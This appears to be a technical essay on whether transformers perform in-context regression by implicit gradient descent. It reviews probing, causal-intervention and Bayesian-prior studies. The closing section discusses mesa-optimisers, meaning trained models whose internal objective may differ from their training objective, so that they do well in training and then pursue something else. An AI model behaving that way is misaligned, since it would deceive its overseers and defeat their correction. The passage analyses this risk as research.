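If a layer moves towards a minimum, applying it again should bring the result closer to that minimum, though the step may need to be shorter. The trained one-layer regression model passed this test for 50 repetitions. The test is less reliable in an ordinary stack of layers, because a repeated layer receives inputs unlike those it received in training.

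The most informative test is to change something and predict the result. In the earlier example, the context pairs were ((1, 0), 2) and ((1, 1), 3), and the query was (1, 2). If we raise one label by 1, each method's prediction changes by a different amount.

| Method | Original prediction | Change if the first label rises by 1 | Change if the second label rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 5.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
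| Two gradient steps | 3.75 | 0 | +1.25 |
| Least squares | 4 | −1 | +2 |
| Softmax head | 2.88 | +0.12 | +0.88 |

Two gradient steps and least squares make similar predictions here, but they respond quite differently to the first label.

We can learn which function of the prompt the model computes by editing the labels, but we have to edit the activations to learn how it computes that function. In the hand-set two-layer model, the second label's slot holds −1 after the first layer. If we change that value to 0, the final prediction should rise from 3.75 to 5.25. We wouldn't expect the same change in a model that computed 3.75 in a different way.

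### Decoding a regression from hidden states

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues compared trained transformers with textbook regression methods, then searched the activations for quantities that such methods compute. On noiseless prompts with eight-dimensional inputs, the predictions of their main model, which had 16 layers, were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of context pairs. With fewer than eight pairs, many linear maps fit perfectly, and the model's predictions agreed with the map with the smallest weights.

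Smaller models behaved differently. Those with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe this as a series of transitions between algorithms. But they compared only two versions of gradient descent, one step on all the pairs and one pass through the pairs in order. A few steps on all the pairs would leave the weights too small, much as ridge regression does, so the models with two to four layers might have been running unfinished gradient descent.

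Probes are small networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from a frozen model's hidden states. In one experiment with four-dimensional inputs, the targets were the moment vector, Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the least-squares weight vector. The probes could recover the moment vector from about layer 7 and the weight vector from about layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the model seems to encode both quantities non-linearly.

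As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on prompts that all had the same regression weights, so it had nothing to learn from the context. Probes recovered the moment vector much less accurately from this model, so not every transformer that reads a list of pairs makes that vector available.

The order also makes sense, but it doesn't help distinguish the candidate algorithms, because they all need the moment vector to calculate the weights. The first gradient step from zero is a multiple of that vector, while least squares multiplies it by an inverse matrix and Newton's iteration by an approximation to that inverse. Finding the weight vector is slightly more informative, since the hand-set gradient layers never store it in a token. However, a non-linear probe that reads several tokens might calculate the weights itself, which isn't especially hard in four dimensions.

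Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They read the activations without changing them, so we don't know whether the model uses the decoded vectors. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, show how misleading a probe can be. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from the last token of the worked examples. Yet replacing that token's vector with one from a different task never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Setting the vector to zero in a middle layer didn't reduce accuracy either.

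### Transformers trained to predict sequences

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, studied models that nobody had trained on regression prompts. The models learned to predict the next observation in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest case, each observation was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise:

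sₜ₊₁ = W\*sₜ + noise

The matrix W\* was random and orthogonal, and each sequence had a new one. A model therefore had to infer W\* from the context. The natural inner loss is

L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where Φ is the implicit model and the sum covers the observations so far. Every observation serves as the label for the one before it and the input for the one after.

A gradient step on this loss needs two consecutive observations in one token, so von Oswald and colleagues expected the first layer to copy each observation into the next token. Linear probes recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but not earlier ones. The theory also implied that the layer must copy more when each observation reveals only part of the system's state. In models trained on such sequences, the probes recovered several earlier observations.

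For the later layers, they proposed a construction that first corrects the query and then takes one gradient step. Successive layers bring the current observation sₜ closer to

(Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ

where 1/λ is a ridge penalty. (MesaNet later used the same correction by design.) Given the exact corrected query, one gradient step from zero yields the ridge solution.

In trained linear attention with six layers, 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 weights of each head with almost no loss of accuracy, but much of this compression may come from the data. Rotating the sequences doesn't change their statistics, so a model gains no benefit from treating one direction differently from another, whatever algorithm it uses. Von Oswald and colleagues also found the compressed formula hard to relate to their construction.

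They therefore turned to probes again and found that both the next observation and the corrected query became easier to decode in later layers. They interpret this as a mixture of gradient steps and query correction. However, they trained a separate probe for each layer, so this evidence has the same weakness as Fu and colleagues' retrained readouts. A single probe that worked at every layer would be better evidence that the layers revise a single prediction.

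The comparison of losses is stronger evidence. Complete transformers with three and seven layers had almost the same error as three and seven steps of the construction, respectively, at every context length. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided fitting the algorithm to the transformer after the fact, because they chose the construction's parameters to minimise its own error.

Some of their tests were causal, in the sense that they changed the model or its input and observed the effect.

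| Test | Result | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for earlier observations | Recoverable after the first layer | Nothing |
| Probes for the next observation and the corrected query | More accurate in later layers | Nothing |
| Averaging trained weights with the 16-number version | Loss almost the same | Weights |
| Replacing one softmax layer with linear attention trained to imitate it | Little effect from the second layer on, if the observations had enough dimensions | One layer |
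| Giving the model regression prompts | Error fell with more pairs, after an initial rise | Input |

The regression prompts are the most convincing evidence, because the theory predicts a specific mistake that a general-purpose regression solver would not be expected to make. In a prompt x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the copying layer also creates spurious pairs such as (y₁, x₂), and the later layers should fit these along with the correct ones. The transformer's error rose and then fell as the prompt grew, and least squares on the same mixture of pairs had a similar error curve. Training a separator token to go between the pairs reduced the error.

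None of these tests edits the pairs that the first layer passes on. In a fully observed linear system, an interpreter could change the first layer's output so that each token carries the observation from two steps back instead of one. If the later layers fit a linear map to whatever pairs they receive, the model should then predict two steps ahead.

### Induction heads

A rival account also begins with a copying layer. An induction head is a two-layer circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts whatever followed them. According to von Oswald and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found that the copying layer appears in language models at about the time when in-context learning improves. For continuous observations, they write the circuit's prediction as

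Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ₊₁, with pᵢ proportional to exp(β sᵢ·sₜ)

This is a kernel smoother. With a large β it returns what followed the single most similar observation.

As the number of dimensions grew, this smoother became less accurate even with the best β, while the error of least squares hardly changed. Close matches become rare in high dimensions. Sharp matching also needs the softmax, but linear attention could replace the trained models' later layers. So for these sequences, the evidence favours regression over matching.

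In text, tokens can repeat exactly. Suppose each distinct token has a unit vector at right angles to all the others. The least-squares map then sends each token to the average of the vectors of the tokens that followed it. After "A B A C A B A", it predicts B with weight ⅔ and C with weight ⅓. An induction head that averages over exact matches gives the same answer, so on such data we can't tell from predictions alone whether a model performs regression or matching. The vectors in a real language model are not all at right angles, so the predictions of regression and matching would differ mainly on tokens that are similar but not identical.

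In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identified circuits causally in a simple discrete setting. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. To find which connections mattered, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

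When training included many chains, the model developed an induction head that estimated transition frequencies from the context. When training included few, it learned to recognise the chain and retrieve its stored transition probabilities. Gibson and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that the recognition circuit can sometimes generalise optimally to new chains. Even optimal predictions on unfamiliar data therefore may not reveal which of the two mechanisms a model uses.

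### Vectors that identify a task

On another account, the model condenses the examples into a vector that specifies the task for later layers. Cheng and Zhang trace this idea to Todd and colleagues, who extracted "function vectors" by averaging activations, and Hendel and colleagues, who applied task vectors to new prompts.

Cheng and Zhang could make a model switch tasks by replacing the vectors at all the example outputs at once. In their best case, a model shown examples of repeating a word wrote the word in capitals instead 94% of the time, but the average across 56 pairs of tasks was only 16.7%. Adding a full stop to the required output could reduce the success rate to zero, so the vectors may encode the format of the answer more than the operation. The study covered only eight simple tasks, and other methods of extracting vectors might work better.

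Task vectors are compatible with regression, because for a one-dimensional label the implicit model's weights are a vector that specifies the task. The two accounts differ over whether the model selects a stored vector, as it presumably does for French translation, or computes a new one from the example pairs.

### Bayesian prediction

A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, the probability of each possible task before it receives any examples. It then updates these probabilities and averages the tasks' predictions. Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning works like this, with a prior learned from the training data.

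For linear regression with Gaussian noise and Gaussian weights, the Bayesian answer is exactly ridge regression. Let the noise have variance σ² and each weight have variance τ². The negative logarithm of the probability of w given the context, multiplied by σ², is

½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (σ²/2τ²)‖w‖²

up to a constant. This is the ridge loss with λ = σ²/τ². The distribution of w is Gaussian, so its average and its most probable value coincide, and the Bayesian prediction uses the ridge solution. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances and found that this λ always gave the best match to their trained model.

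We should expect any sufficiently capable model to match the Bayesian prediction, since that prediction minimises the outer loss. A model could calculate it by running gradient descent to convergence, by Newton's iteration, or by inverting a matrix, so a model can be Bayesian in its answers and still use gradient descent to reach them. To distinguish the methods, we need to examine unfinished calculations, test unfamiliar inputs or edit activations.

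We can, however, test which prior the answers match. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained eight-layer transformers on a fixed list of M regression tasks. Each training prompt used one task from the list, with new inputs and noise. The researchers drew the tasks in the list from a Gaussian distribution, so there are two Bayesian predictors to compare.

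| | Prior on the M training tasks | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit weights | Weighted average of the listed weights | Ridge solution |
| Best possible for | Tasks on the list | New Gaussian tasks |
| Effect of changing the labels | Non-linear | Linear |

With the list as the prior, each task gets a weight proportional to exp(−e/2σ²), where e is its total squared error on the context. Suppose the list contains only the functions y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt contains the pair (1, 5) four times. With σ² = 0.25, this predictor puts almost all its weight on y = 3x, whereas ridge regression gives a slope of 4.7.

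When trained on up to about 64 tasks with eight-dimensional inputs, the transformers behaved like a predictor whose prior is the list of training tasks, and they did poorly on new tasks. They evidently matched the examples in a prompt to training tasks instead of fitting a new task. Gradient descent on least squares can't explain this behaviour if its starting point and step sizes don't depend on the labels, because its predictions then change linearly with the labels.

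With more tasks, the models moved towards ridge regression. Training on more prompts from the same list of tasks moved the model away from ridge regression when the list was shorter than a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, further training moved the model closer, even though the optimal predictor for the training tasks would have had a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because the model departs from that optimal predictor, though it is still close to Bayesian for the wider distribution from which the tasks came.

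The transformer did better on new tasks than the best predictor the researchers could make by blurring the training tasks. This is evidence against the idea that the model simply blurs a list too long to remember. Training a smaller model for longer, to two million steps, did not change its threshold.

Gibson and colleagues found in their Markov-chain experiments that models trained on an intermediate number of chains first generalised and later memorised. They suggest that models generalise indefinitely only above a second, higher threshold, because there are then too many chains to store reliably. An interpreter may therefore find a regression algorithm at one stage of a model's training and a recognition circuit at another.

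Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, stress that a match with a proposed algorithm is necessary but doesn't prove that the model runs it. They test whether two models share an algorithm by comparing the hidden representations of many variants of each. In one test, they hand-coded six ways to check whether a list was a permutation and made 100 variants of each. All the models were at least 96% accurate. The similarity score averaged 0.43 between different methods based on sorting, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. One could compare a trained regression transformer in the same way with hand-set models that run GD++ or Newton's iteration.

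### Whether these models are mesa-optimisers

The optimisation reading matters for AI safety because of a concern that Hubinger and colleagues described in *Risks from learned optimization in advanced machine learning systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. If its objective differs from the one it was trained on, it could perform well in training and then competently pursue something else.

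von Oswald and colleagues call the process in their models mesa-optimisation, mainly to emphasise that training produced it. They present the models as a concrete toy example of what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

There is a reasonable case for calling gradient descent inside a model optimisation. Ordinary training counts as optimisation even though gradient descent doesn't list alternatives and compare their scores, so it would be odd to require this of gradient descent inside a model. The inner loss also affects behaviour beyond the training data. On regression prompts, the models kept fitting pairs of consecutive tokens even though almost half of those pairs were spurious. This is a small, harmless case of a learned objective that differs from what the user wants.

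The case against rests on the words "search" and "explicitly represented". A hand-set gradient layer never computes the loss or checks whether to accept a step. Its weights contain a fixed formula for the step, and we use the objective to explain why that formula works. For one layer that starts from zero, this explanation isn't unique, because the same formula is a gradient step on both the squared loss and −(W k)·v. The case for a definite objective is stronger for a stack of layers that subtracts its predictions from the labels. But in the construction with a corrected query, most layers solve a system of linear equations, which we wouldn't usually call a search.

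The proposed edit to the copying layer could clarify part of this dispute. If changing the pairs made the later layers fit a different relationship, one component would determine what the model fits and another would do the fitting. This would be closer to an explicitly represented objective than a single formula is, although the later layers would still determine how the model measures fit.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how broadly to use the word "mesa-optimiser". The small models arguably qualify if it means any trained model that runs an optimisation procedure on its context, but there isn't enough evidence that they meet a narrower definition, which requires searching with an explicitly represented objective. The distinction matters because the safety concern is mostly about models that choose actions or plans, while these models choose a linear map that predicts the next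 observation. To show the more worrying kind of mesa-optimisation, researchers would need to find a representation of the goal in a model that acts, change it, and observe that the model's plans changed to serve the new goal.
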